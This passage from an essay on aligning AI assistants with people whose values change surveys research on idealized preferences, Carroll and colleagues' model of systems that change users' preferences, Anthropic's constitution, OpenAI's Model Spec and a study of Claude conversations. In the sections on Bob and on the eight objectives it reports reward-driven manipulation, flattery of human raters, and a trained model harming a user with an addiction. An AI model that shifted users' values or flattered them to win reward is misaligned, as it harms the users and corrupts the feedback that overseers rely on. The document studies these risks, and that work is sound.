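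Joe Carlsmith examines the wider problem in his 2021 essay "On the Limits of Idealized Values". He sees the appeal of idealization, since people already ask themselves what they would think if they were calmer or understood things better. But he argues that different ways of idealizing someone may well lead to different verdicts, with nothing to make one of them correct. The young woman might think for a year or a thousand years, alone or with friends, and read the theologians before the novelists or after. We could ask her idealized self which procedure to use, but we would need a procedure to produce that self, and several procedures might each yield a self who recommends that same procedure.

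Carlsmith thinks people eventually have to decide for themselves what to care about. They can still learn from their imagined selves, as they might from a wise friend, without treating any of them as the final authority. If he is right, the present self can't delegate the whole decision, because choosing whom to consult is already part of it. His argument doesn't affect simple cases. Under every sensible procedure, Lonnie should drink something other than milk, and if all the procedures also agreed about the young woman, it would hardly matter which one she used.

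### Reflection that people actually do

Some recent work on AI relies less on what people would conclude after ideal reflection. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that coherent extrapolated volition still makes human wants the final standard. If idealized people approved of well-meant lies, an AI system that followed their volition would lie. They would instead train AI systems to be competent, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They argue that these properties are useful for almost any goal and that developers can test for them today.

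Kazeev and Phan use the word "aspirations", but they don't ask anyone to reflect. They infer what people aspire to from surveys and from cases where people's behaviour differs from their stated values, such as when people say they want honest AI systems and then reward flattering ones. This is decent evidence that people want honesty in general, but it doesn't show how much honesty they would choose after thinking about a particular case. Kazeev and Phan also leave disagreements, such as the one between individualism and collectivism, to the people who have them. A system that met their standards could give the young woman accurate information about both lives, but the standards don't determine which she should choose.

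In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems and the institutions around them should both serve what people value. They say that theories that correct for the effects of ignorance or bias on people's preferences rely on outside judgments, because somebody has to decide what counts as full information. They would rather have AI systems represent values together with the reasons for them, which might let a system distinguish a person who has reconsidered what matters from one whose values have drifted under pressure or manipulation.

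One test Edelman and colleagues describe is whether a new value improves on the old one from the person's own point of view, for instance by correcting an error or filling a gap. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person they are talking to, which explains when honesty should come first and when tact should. This test fits much ordinary moral growth, but people can describe changes in opposite directions as improvements. A woman who leaves the Amish may say that her old values left out her own talents, and a convert to Orthodox Judaism may say that hers left out God. Edelman and colleagues offer arguments and early examples rather than measurements, and they describe such models as still mostly theoretical.

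Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether a reflective dialogue with a person helps a language model predict that person's judgments. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated character pick apples in an orchard shared with three others, and said whether it was behaving respectfully. A language model then guessed which features each person was relying on, suggested others they might consider, and asked them to explain why these did or didn't matter. A second language model used the conversation to predict how the person would judge new scenes. It was right 68 per cent of the time (with "respectful" and "not respectful" judgments weighted equally), compared with 59 per cent for a similar system that skipped the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable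 accident, and the predictions were right 65 per cent of the time with the dialogue and 53 per cent without it.

The reflective system's main practical advantage is that it needed only a handful of examples from each person. In the car study, though, a simpler statistical model given 30 of a person's answers did better, at 79 per cent. Participants in the orchard study disagreed a lot about what respect required. One cared only whether the character stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each used seven criteria.

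How the participants' opinions changed during the exercise is more relevant here. Several said their idea of respect had changed, and five had reconsidered it after seeing the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues count this as evidence that reflection helps people work out what they think. It may be, but the participants judged the test scenes after the dialogue, so the system was predicting opinions it had helped to form, which may explain some of its advantage. Edelman and colleagues warn more generally that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what a person wanted from what the system suggested and the person accepted. Researchers could separate the two by having people also judge the same scenes before the dialogue, and by giving a second group different suggestions to see whether they end up with a different idea of respect.

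## An AI system that can change what its user wants

The volunteers who talked through the orchard scenes changed some of their ideas about respect, although the system only had to predict their answers. A system rewarded for satisfying people could score better by changing them, whether on purpose or by accident. Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice, who had told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing Alice's worries about her health produced more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant now disregards her rule and supports her in eating badly. She ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did, though she would have been horrified by it when she made the rule.

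In the adoption cases, a government set out to change what someone wanted. Alice's developers aimed only to satisfy her, but the best way to do that included changing what she wanted. An objective like theirs creates an influence incentive. To check for one, Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's values would develop if the system did nothing with how they would develop under each of the system's best strategies. The incentive exists if the values develop differently under every best strategy, even if that change is only a side effect.

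### A reward function that can change

Engineers often describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns each step a number. The system looks for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps (the horizon). The reward function stays the same throughout.

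Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. If s is the state of the world and a is the system's action, the model gives the probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that the world moves to s′ while the person moves to θ′. So one action can affect both what happens to the person and how they will judge it.

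A person's reward function here is whatever the best available learning method would infer from the feedback they give in a given cognitive state. It also evaluates moments when they might be in a different state, much as a sober person can say what friends should do with them when they are drunk. Real feedback also reflects hunger, bias and false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count going from hungry to full as a change of values, but they doubt that any existing method can cleanly separate such influences from values.

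They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. If Alice would choose the same lunch however her values changed, the case is not ambiguous, and her assistant could order it. In an ambiguous case, somebody has to decide which reward functions count before any policy can be called best.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

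The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original outlook. The two versions of Bob rate each step as follows.

| Who rates the step | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

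Bob currently wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a believer. If he did become a conspiracy theorist, he would want always to see it, even if he later lost his belief. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

One could score each step by the reward function Bob has at the time, since he is the one living through it. His present self rates the first step of conspiracy theories at −100. By the next step he is a believer, and he rates every further step at 100. Over a horizon of H steps, converting him therefore scores

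−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

while leaving him alone scores 10H. Over two steps, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0. Over three, converting him wins by 100 to 30, and over ten by 800 to 100. The first Bob's horror is a one-off cost, and a system that plans far enough ahead will always find it worth paying. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

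If Bob has a single reward function that takes his frame of mind as an input, the designer must still decide what reward a step gets when two frames of mind disagree about it. The obvious choice is to use Bob's frame of mind at the time, but that is the same objective written differently. It also ignores what the present Bob thinks about his life as a believer, which was the reason for worrying about him.

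A bolder reply is that if the numbers are right, Bob should be converted, because he will gain far more than he loses. This assumes that rewards at different times can be added up and that both selves share a scale, which Pettigrew's weights also require. If the believer's rewards were a tenth as large, each later step would earn only 10, the same as doing nothing, and the system could never recover the initial loss.

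If the present Bob knows the system will add up a thousand later steps, he could strengthen his objection by rating the first step at −200,000. The believer could then raise his own ratings, and the present Bob could lower his further. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest never settles. A method that learns from people's feedback would have to stop each self from exaggerating to outweigh the other.

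A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but not every user. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because its plan includes the extra click but not the user's later disappointment. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon can make other strategies possible, such as building up an addiction over more than one step. Changing the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another.

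### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose reward function counts, testing each on Bob and on Derek, a character adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it and rate each further step at −10.

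The table gives the best policy under each objective.

| Objective | Whose endorsement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step, for that step | Converts him, if the horizon is longer than two steps | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The last self, for every step | Converts him, even over one step | Keeps him writing until the last step, then stops |
| Initial reward | The first self, for every step | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one | Makes him a poet and keeps him one |
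| Natural-shift reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how his values develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The self at each step, with no thought for later steps | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer once he is one | Makes him a poet |
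| Privileged reward | One self chosen by the designer | Converts him if the designer chooses the believer | Makes him a poet if the designer chooses the ambitious Derek |
| Improvement by every self's lights | Every self he could become, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward does worst on Bob, because after just one step of conspiracy theories he rates them at 100. With Derek, the system pushes him to write until the last step and then lets him stop, presumably so that he is ambitious again in time to approve of all the poetry. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may have already persuaded them to like it. Carroll and colleagues see flattery by chatbots as one result. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described training a model to get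 thumbs-up ratings from users. The ratings rose, but on rare occasions the model behaved harmfully towards a user called Pedro, whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction.

A system that optimizes initial reward gains nothing by making its user easier to please, because it is judged by the preferences he had at the start. This works if Bob starts out as he is now. But if he is already a believer when the developers record his preferences, the system will keep him one, and if he somehow loses his belief, it will convert him again. Recording his preferences again each year wouldn't help much, since each year he would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a player in the cooking game *Overcooked* who likes delivering plates of soup but would come to enjoy carrying onions after trying it. A robot partner that optimizes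 for the player's initial tastes does best by blocking the way to the pot so that the player never delivers an onion.

Lock-in would also rule out some influence that most people would welcome. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An assistant locked to a believer's initial values would have avoided such a conversation.

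Derek's case shows that optimizing for a person's initial values can even change those values. Derek is ambitious at first and rates the life of a poet so highly that the system steers him into it, but living that life makes him hate poetry. The system keeps encouraging him anyway, because it counts only his initial values. Natural-shift reward has the same result, since Derek would have stayed ambitious without the system. That objective lets people outgrow their initial values, but it assumes that the values they would have developed on their own are good enough.

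The ideal adviser and coherent extrapolated volition both fall under privileged reward. A designer could choose the preferences of an idealized Derek who knows what a poet's days are like, even if the real Derek can never reach that state. This is fine if the designer chooses well, but the other objectives were meant to avoid the difficulty of choosing.

Real-time reward gives an acceptable result for Derek and a bad one for Bob, while initial reward does the reverse. A formula somewhere between them could probably get both cases right, but Carroll and colleagues give an example to discourage looking for one. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will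 be tired again.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only the numbers must recommend both nudging Diana and converting Bob, or neither. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, at least if she had hired it for that purpose, and hardly anyone would want Bob converted. (Even Diana's case is not entirely clear, because she may have good reason to want an evening on the sofa.) A richer description could distinguish the two cases by adding that the theories are false and exercise is healthy, or that Diana was rested when she asked to be nudged. But those facts would then decide the matter instead of the numbers, and a designer would have to foresee every such fact that an assistant might encounter.

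### Why a veto for every self may permit only inaction

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective to avoid choosing between a person's possible selves. It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From the allowed policies, the system picks one for which no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. The system may still change people, but only if every possible self would consider them no worse off than if the system had never existed.

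Doing nothing is the only policy that passes for Bob. His present self gives H steps of it a total of 10H, and each step of conspiracy theories lowers that total by 110. He therefore vetoes any policy that includes such a step, however delighted his later, believing self would be. Diana's tired self vetoes the nudges in the same way. Constrained real-time reward is similarly cautious. It forbids the system from altering how someone's values develop, so the system can't do much as a teacher or a therapist.

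The veto also rules out more as systems become more capable, because every self a system could produce has a veto, including selves it never will produce. Suppose a system could turn Bob into a fanatic who thinks algebra is evil. That fanatic could veto Bob's algebra lessons even though he will never exist. Excluding such selves would fix this, but someone would have to decide which selves are too strange to count.

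Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes this test, so a system would probably recommend it often. But inaction can always pass without being recommended often, because the system must choose something else whenever all of a person's possible selves agree that it is better. How often they agree depends on how much they differ, and they are likely to differ greatly for the changes that matter most.

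Another example shows that requiring unanimous approval can be too weak as well as too hard to meet. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of Charlie rates this policy at least as highly as doing nothing, and the objective recommends it. But the anxious Charlie rates his day at −5, while the original Charlie, who was mildly disappointed with himself, would have rated his day at −1. Each self judges how much Charlie drinks by its own target, and none has to compare being anxious with being calm.

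The approach needs a clear definition of inaction. This is easy in Bob's case, since the system can simply not share conspiracy theories with him. But when Alice asks for fast food, her assistant can order it, refuse or fail to reply, and each of these will affect her. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice. They also note that their reward functions rate steps and do not directly rate changes from one reward function to another, so Alice can express a dislike of burgers in this model more easily than a wish not to be talked into liking them.

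### Telling a changed mind from a careless answer

The example gives us Bob's two sets of ratings, but a real assistant has to infer from what people say and do whether their values have changed at all. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life the transplant would add, how long they had waited, and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of the details and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

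The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When people saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer around 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers changed least when nearly everything favoured one patient and most when the two patients had different advantages. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models' predictions for new cases differed more when the sessions were further apart.

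Nothing much happened to these people between sessions, so it would be surprising if a fifth of their moral views had changed in a fortnight. Tiredness and inattention must explain some of the inconsistency in their answers. But people who took longer to answer were less consistent, even allowing for how hard they found each comparison, which suggests that haste wasn't the only cause. Some seemed to simplify their approach over time and consider fewer details. This could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were bored with the kidney comparisons, and their choices would look the same in either case.

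Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow real changes in a person's values and ignore noise, but that it can't distinguish the two from choices alone. The repeated comparisons might help a little. Few people change their values between the tenth question and the fiftieth, so the rate of reversals within a session is a rough measure of noise. A higher rate between sessions would be better evidence of real change. Asking people why they changed their answer would help more, though they may make up a reason on the spot.

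If Alice's assistant treats her request for fast food as noise, it may hold her to a rule she has thoughtfully given up. But if it treats the request as a change of values, it may drop the rule because of one bad afternoon. Models trained on people's past choices also had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher for less consistent participants than for more consistent ones.

*HorizonBench* (2026) tests how well assistants keep up with a user's preferences over many conversations. It avoids the problem by generating the conversations from preferences that its designers already know. A life event causes each change in preference, and afterward only the new preference counts as correct. This is sensible for a user who used to want long answers and now wants short ones. But an assistant that passed the test would have learned to favor the user's present preferences whenever it noticed a change. It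 would do this even for Alice, who asked it in advance not to, and no one would have considered whether it should.

### The cost of holding on to old values

An assistant that remembers its user will often act on values the user held some time ago. Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model and a simulation to study what happens if everybody has such an assistant. They represent a user's values as a point V in a space, the assistant's picture of those values as another point M, and the values that best suit current social conditions as a third, E. At each step the user moves a little towards E by learning from experience and a little towards their neighbours, with some random wandering. They also move towards M by the amount α(M − V), because they rely on an assistant that acts on its picture of them. The assistant meanwhile updates that picture by mixing in the user's latest values:

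M(next) = (1 − λ)M + λV.

A small λ means that the picture is slow to change.

In an invented example without neighbours or wandering, V and M both start at 0 and conditions suddenly shift to 1. A user who closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each step reaches 0.49 after three steps on their own. With an assistant for which α is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the same user reaches only 0.29, because at each step the assistant pulls them back towards the person they used to be.

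Tomašev and colleagues found that holding the strength of this pull fixed can stop people and groups from adapting in time and lock them into values that no longer suit their circumstances. They also describe a "trust trap". In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values matches the values they hold. If the picture and the values are both out of date, the user has no reason to trust the assistant less. They favour assistants that adapt, and cite Paul and Pettigrew on the case against freezing people's preferences.

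The simulation shows how lock-in can happen without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence that lock-in is bad for people, because the model defines a person's utility by how closely their values fit their surroundings. If everyone in Bob's town took up the conspiracy theory, refusing to join them would lower his utility in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary and say they are making no ethical claims. Alice's case also complicates the question of harm, because she asked to be pulled back towards her old values.

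### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran think AI systems can't avoid influencing people and should do so within limits. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints. One is reflective endorsement, which they assess from the person's final state. The system fails this constraint if the person would then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.

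Bob's conversion easily meets the endorsement constraint, because he ends up a conspiracy theorist who would not have had it any other way. As with the nudge to adopt, the influence produced the person who now judges it, so whether it was acceptable depends on the other four constraints.

The inner coherence constraint limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. Bob would have a lot of this conflict while half-converted, when he can't stop watching the videos but still thinks of himself as a sensible man, and none once fully converted. Since the constraint adds up conflict over time, a quick and thorough conversion could pass where a partial one would fail, even though the thorough one is worse.

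Bounded influence does better. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline policy, and limits both the gap at each moment and its total over time. If we set the distance between the two Bobs at 1, a limit of 0.5 on the gap rules out a system that is certain to convert him. But the limit applies to average preferences, so it would allow a system that had a 10 per cent chance of converting Bob, because the average gap would be only 0.1. If Bob were converted, the change in him would be just as complete.

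A larger problem is that these limits restrict how far someone moves, regardless of direction. Diana's change measures as large as Bob's, and so does a believer's return to his senses. Because the total gap keeps growing for as long as a change lasts, any fixed limit on it will eventually forbid every lasting change, including a lasting love of mathematics. Kanwal and Tran partly deal with this by letting the baseline vary, so that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. But if the baseline for Bob were an ordinary video feed that would have converted him anyway, the system could convert him too without any of the change counting toward its limit.

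Epistemic integrity is the constraint that best fits Bob's case. It forbids a system from influencing a person in ways expected to increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this rules out Bob's conversion but not Diana's exercise or a believer's recovery. It would also stop Alice's assistant from telling her that her diet is harmless when it isn't, but not from gradually getting her to care less about her health while her factual beliefs stayed accurate. Nor does it rule out Derek becoming a miserable poet or the childless person becoming a happy parent, since both changes can happen without any false beliefs.

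The last constraint, empowerment, requires a system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. This protection weakens as the system understands a person better, so it does little for Bob, since the ratings of both his selves are known. It would help more with a real user whose wishes are unclear.

On this test, the other constraints can stop Bob's conversion, mainly because it involves falsehoods and because a designer can set a tight limit on influence. The endorsement of his final self contributes nothing to this result. When a change involves no false beliefs, preventing it depends almost entirely on the limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran explicitly leave others to decide the limit's size, its baseline and how to measure it, and they describe these choices as partly normative. Their broader target of well-being might give Bob some extra protection if being a conspiracy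 theorist is bad for him whatever he thinks. But the system has to estimate his well-being from his behaviour, feedback and language, and his feedback after the conversion will be very positive.

### Informed preferences and real changes of value

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They begin with the most promising defence of preferences, that an assistant can aim at what someone would want if they knew more. It could even model how that person reasons to work out what they would want after thinking harder. This works when someone's wants change because they have learned something.

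Appealing to a person's better-informed preferences doesn't help when their values change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, as with the student who fell in love with carpentry. An assistant could follow whatever the person wants now, but it might then gain by changing those wants. It could allow only legitimate changes, but nobody has a general account of which changes are legitimate.

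Another option is to weigh a person's selves against each other, as Pettigrew does. Tan and colleagues object that the weights are hard to choose, and that the method ignores the practical unity of a person, who has to live one life and isn't a mere collection of moments. The second objection seems weaker. Alice is one person with one lunch to order, but her assistant can't work out from this what the lunch should be.

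Tan and colleagues also suggest a technical way to remove the incentive to change people's instructions. If an assistant adds up its rewards across everything its user might ask for, it can gain by persuading the user to ask for something easier. Following work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, they propose leaving gaps in the assistant's preferences. It would rank the ways of helping Alice while she keeps her rule, and separately rank the ways of helping her after she drops it, but it would have no preference between her keeping the rule and her dropping it. It would then have nothing to gain by talking her out of it. None of the eight earlier objectives has this feature, except perhaps where a constraint or veto happens to imitate it. They say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into large systems. Even an assistant with no preference about whether Alice changes could still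 change her by accident.

Their main proposal is to train assistants to meet a standard of good assistance. On their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what someone values. When a choice is hard and neither option is clearly better, it helps the person choose well without trying to steer them. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over an immediate request. It lets those values develop through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection and even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people's values.

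For Alice, this supports acting much as a sensible friend would. The assistant could remind her of the rule, ask whether anything has changed, and perhaps ask again after lunch. If she still wanted to drop the rule, the assistant would drop it. Bob's system would not try to convert him, because that would be manipulation whether or not he later approved. Under this standard, neither the earlier nor the later self of either person has the final say. The standard limits what an assistant may do to any of them, much as consent rules that no single patient wrote limit what a good doctor does.

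This is more workable than looking for the one correct reward function, and developers already do something close to it. The people who rate a chatbot's answers in training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it fits what they want for their own lives. But someone still has to decide what is "acceptable", such as whether an assistant may encourage Derek to write, or how many times it should remind Alice of her rule before it becomes a nuisance. Tan and colleagues think society should settle such standards collectively, but until it does, the companies that build assistants have to write their own.

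## Claude's rules on reliance, and what its users approved and regretted

Anthropic, which develops the AI assistant Claude, published its own standard of good assistance, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. It describes the character and behaviour the company is aiming for, and Anthropic uses it to train its models. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and significant parts were written by Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who argued that different ways of idealizing a person may lead to different verdicts. One of the rules nevertheless appeals to an idealized user. Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest, and the acceptable kinds of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection".

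### Which version of the user Claude should serve

For example, someone may ask for code without wanting to learn how to write it. They would probably feel the same after thinking it over, so Claude can write the code. But if they have said that they want to become a better programmer, the request conflicts with that earlier wish, much as Alice's order for fast food conflicted with her rule. Askell and Carlsmith also make an exception when Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for someone. If a person turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

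The rule works well for code, since a programmer would probably want the code whether they reflected for an hour or a year. It is less helpful when relying on Claude changes what the person wants. Someone who has confided in Claude every night for a year may endorse the habit on reflection, partly because it has made their friends seem like hard work. Before they started, the idea might have appalled them. To apply the rule, somebody has to decide whether the person's earlier or later judgment counts.

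Reliance is only one part of being helpful. Askell and Carlsmith list five things Claude should pay attention to when someone asks for help, and they don't all represent the same version of the user.

| What Claude should attend to | An example from the constitution | Whose view it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content | The present self |
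| Final goals | Someone fixing one bug probably wants the whole program to work | The present self, slightly better informed |
| Background standards | A programmer would rather not switch to another programming language | The present self, if they had thought to mention it |
| Autonomy | A user can insist on a repair that Claude disagrees with | The present self, even if mistaken |
| Wellbeing | A user whose boss will fire them if the code fails may be under stress | The later self, who lives with the result |

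Four of the five favor the present self. Final goals and background standards involve only about as much idealizing as Lonnie needed when he craved milk. Most users would agree once somebody pointed out the other bugs. Askell and Carlsmith warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but no more often than necessary.

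When someone makes a choice that is likely to go badly for them, autonomy and wellbeing conflict, and Askell and Carlsmith lean towards autonomy. If a person decides to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. Concern for wellbeing mainly affects how Claude treats the person. People generally regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, and moralizing as disrespectful, and Claude can draw on this common wisdom without a theory of what is good for each user. This approach is close to the standard of good assistance that Tan and colleagues recommend.

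### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a comparable document called the Model Spec. OpenAI announced a revised version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company says it made the update because more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

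The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI describes as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. This starts from the present self but goes beyond the literal request. Supporting human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves, which also benefits their future selves. Care means attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, including people outside the conversation.

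OpenAI is wary of having a model act on its own idea of the good. In March 2026, before the revision, OpenAI explained that it wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users. It said that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry seems to apply to the good of a single user, since a company that trained its assistant to overrule people for their own sake would be deciding how millions of them should live.

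Anthropic explicitly counts the user's long-term wellbeing as part of being helpful, while OpenAI puts more weight on intent and on people's ability to choose. This difference in emphasis may not show up often in practice.

### Leaving for a monastery within a week

Suppose Owen, an accountant, tells an AI assistant that he wants to be living in a monastery within a week. He asks for a resignation letter, a letter to the abbot and a plan for giving away his savings.

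His immediate desires are clear, but his final goal is not. He may want a life of prayer, or he may want to get away from his boss, in which case moving to another accountancy firm would be enough. Claude could ask him which it is. If he says prayer, Claude would be assuming too much by deciding that he really needed a holiday. His background standards presumably include a resignation letter polite enough to get him a reference.

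Autonomy clearly favours writing the letters, because the choice concerns Owen's own life and he has a strong claim to decide for himself whether to find out who he would become. Wellbeing is harder to apply because it isn't clear whose wellbeing to consider. Ten years from now, Owen might be equally grateful whether he had become a monk without delay or had been delayed and was an accountant, so an assistant couldn't decide what to do by predicting his approval.

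A third possible Owen leaves the monastery after three months with no job or savings. He is easier to take into account because he would judge the week's events by roughly the values Owen has now. He would probably wish he had kept some money.

An assistant can protect this third Owen without choosing between the other two. Monasteries usually require a long trial period before binding vows, so Owen can try the life and still leave. Resigning and giving away his savings are much harder to undo. Claude could tell him this, suggest that he visit first or ask for unpaid leave, and advise him to keep the money until he takes his vows. If he still wants the letters, Claude should write them. Askell and Carlsmith would consider it a failure if Claude refused, lectured him, or deliberately wrote a weak letter without telling him.

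The revised Model Spec seems to support much the same response. Faithfulness to intent favours helping Owen with the letters. Supporting his agency means making sure he knows which steps he can reverse. Care might mean asking about his mother if he supports her, or about his clients if their taxes are due within a week.

The case gets harder if the assistant remembers him. Suppose that last winter Owen said he starts thinking about monasteries whenever he is exhausted, and asked the assistant to talk him out of it next time. Newsroom America reports that the Spec now has guidance on how memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The memory is good evidence that Owen may be exhausted, but it doesn't settle whether his request last winter can override his wishes on Monday. Anthropic's example of the would-be programmer raises the same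 question, because Anthropic gives an earlier wish some weight but doesn't say how much.

Harder examples would help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of its new examples are obvious because several reasons support the same answer. Such examples can't teach a model what to do when the reasons conflict, as they do for Owen.

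### A week of conversations with Claude

Documents like these describe what a company intends. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what happened in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation. The team looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make value judgements that are not authentically their own (value judgement distortion), or act in ways that don't fit their values (action distortion).

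Anthropic illustrates the three kinds with someone deciding whether to quit their job. Claude might mislead them about whether they're suited to other work. It might lead them to care about titles and pay when they actually value creative work. Or it might write a cover letter that emphasizes qualifications they aren't confident in and leaves out what motivates them, and they might send it unchanged.

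A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to it. They compare this to a patient's position with a doctor. Even with an excellent doctor there is a potential for harm, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and knows more about the illness.

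A small Claude model first filtered out about 93 per cent of the conversations, such as those about computer code, and a larger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. In severe reality distortion, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours and the intelligence services are stalking them. In severe value judgement distortion, a user might repeatedly ask whether they are a good person and say that they trust Claude's judgement above their own. In severe action distortion, a user might hand over decisions in many areas of life.

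According to Anthropic, severe potential for reality distortion appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgement distortion in 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The severe rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

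The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ones on 50 conversations, and the two matched exactly in about 74 per cent of cases and were within one level of each other in 96 per cent. The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because on a four-level scale it counts "moderate" as close to "severe", and the headline rates depend on that distinction. In a separate check, the first model wrongly discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

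Claude seldom had to push people into this. Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. In one group of conversations, people came back 50 or 100 times for the exact words to send to someone they were dating, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait.

Sharma and colleagues don't treat all such deference as harmful. People lose the ability to navigate by the stars when they get GPS, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone else's authority. Owen wants to do this by becoming a monk and promising to obey an abbot. If he can endorse that on reflection, perhaps he could also endorse letting an assistant make his romantic decisions. But monks usually make their promise after a long trial, and they know whom they are promising to obey. Someone who asks an assistant for one text message and is still asking three months later may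 never have decided to defer to it.

### What users approved of

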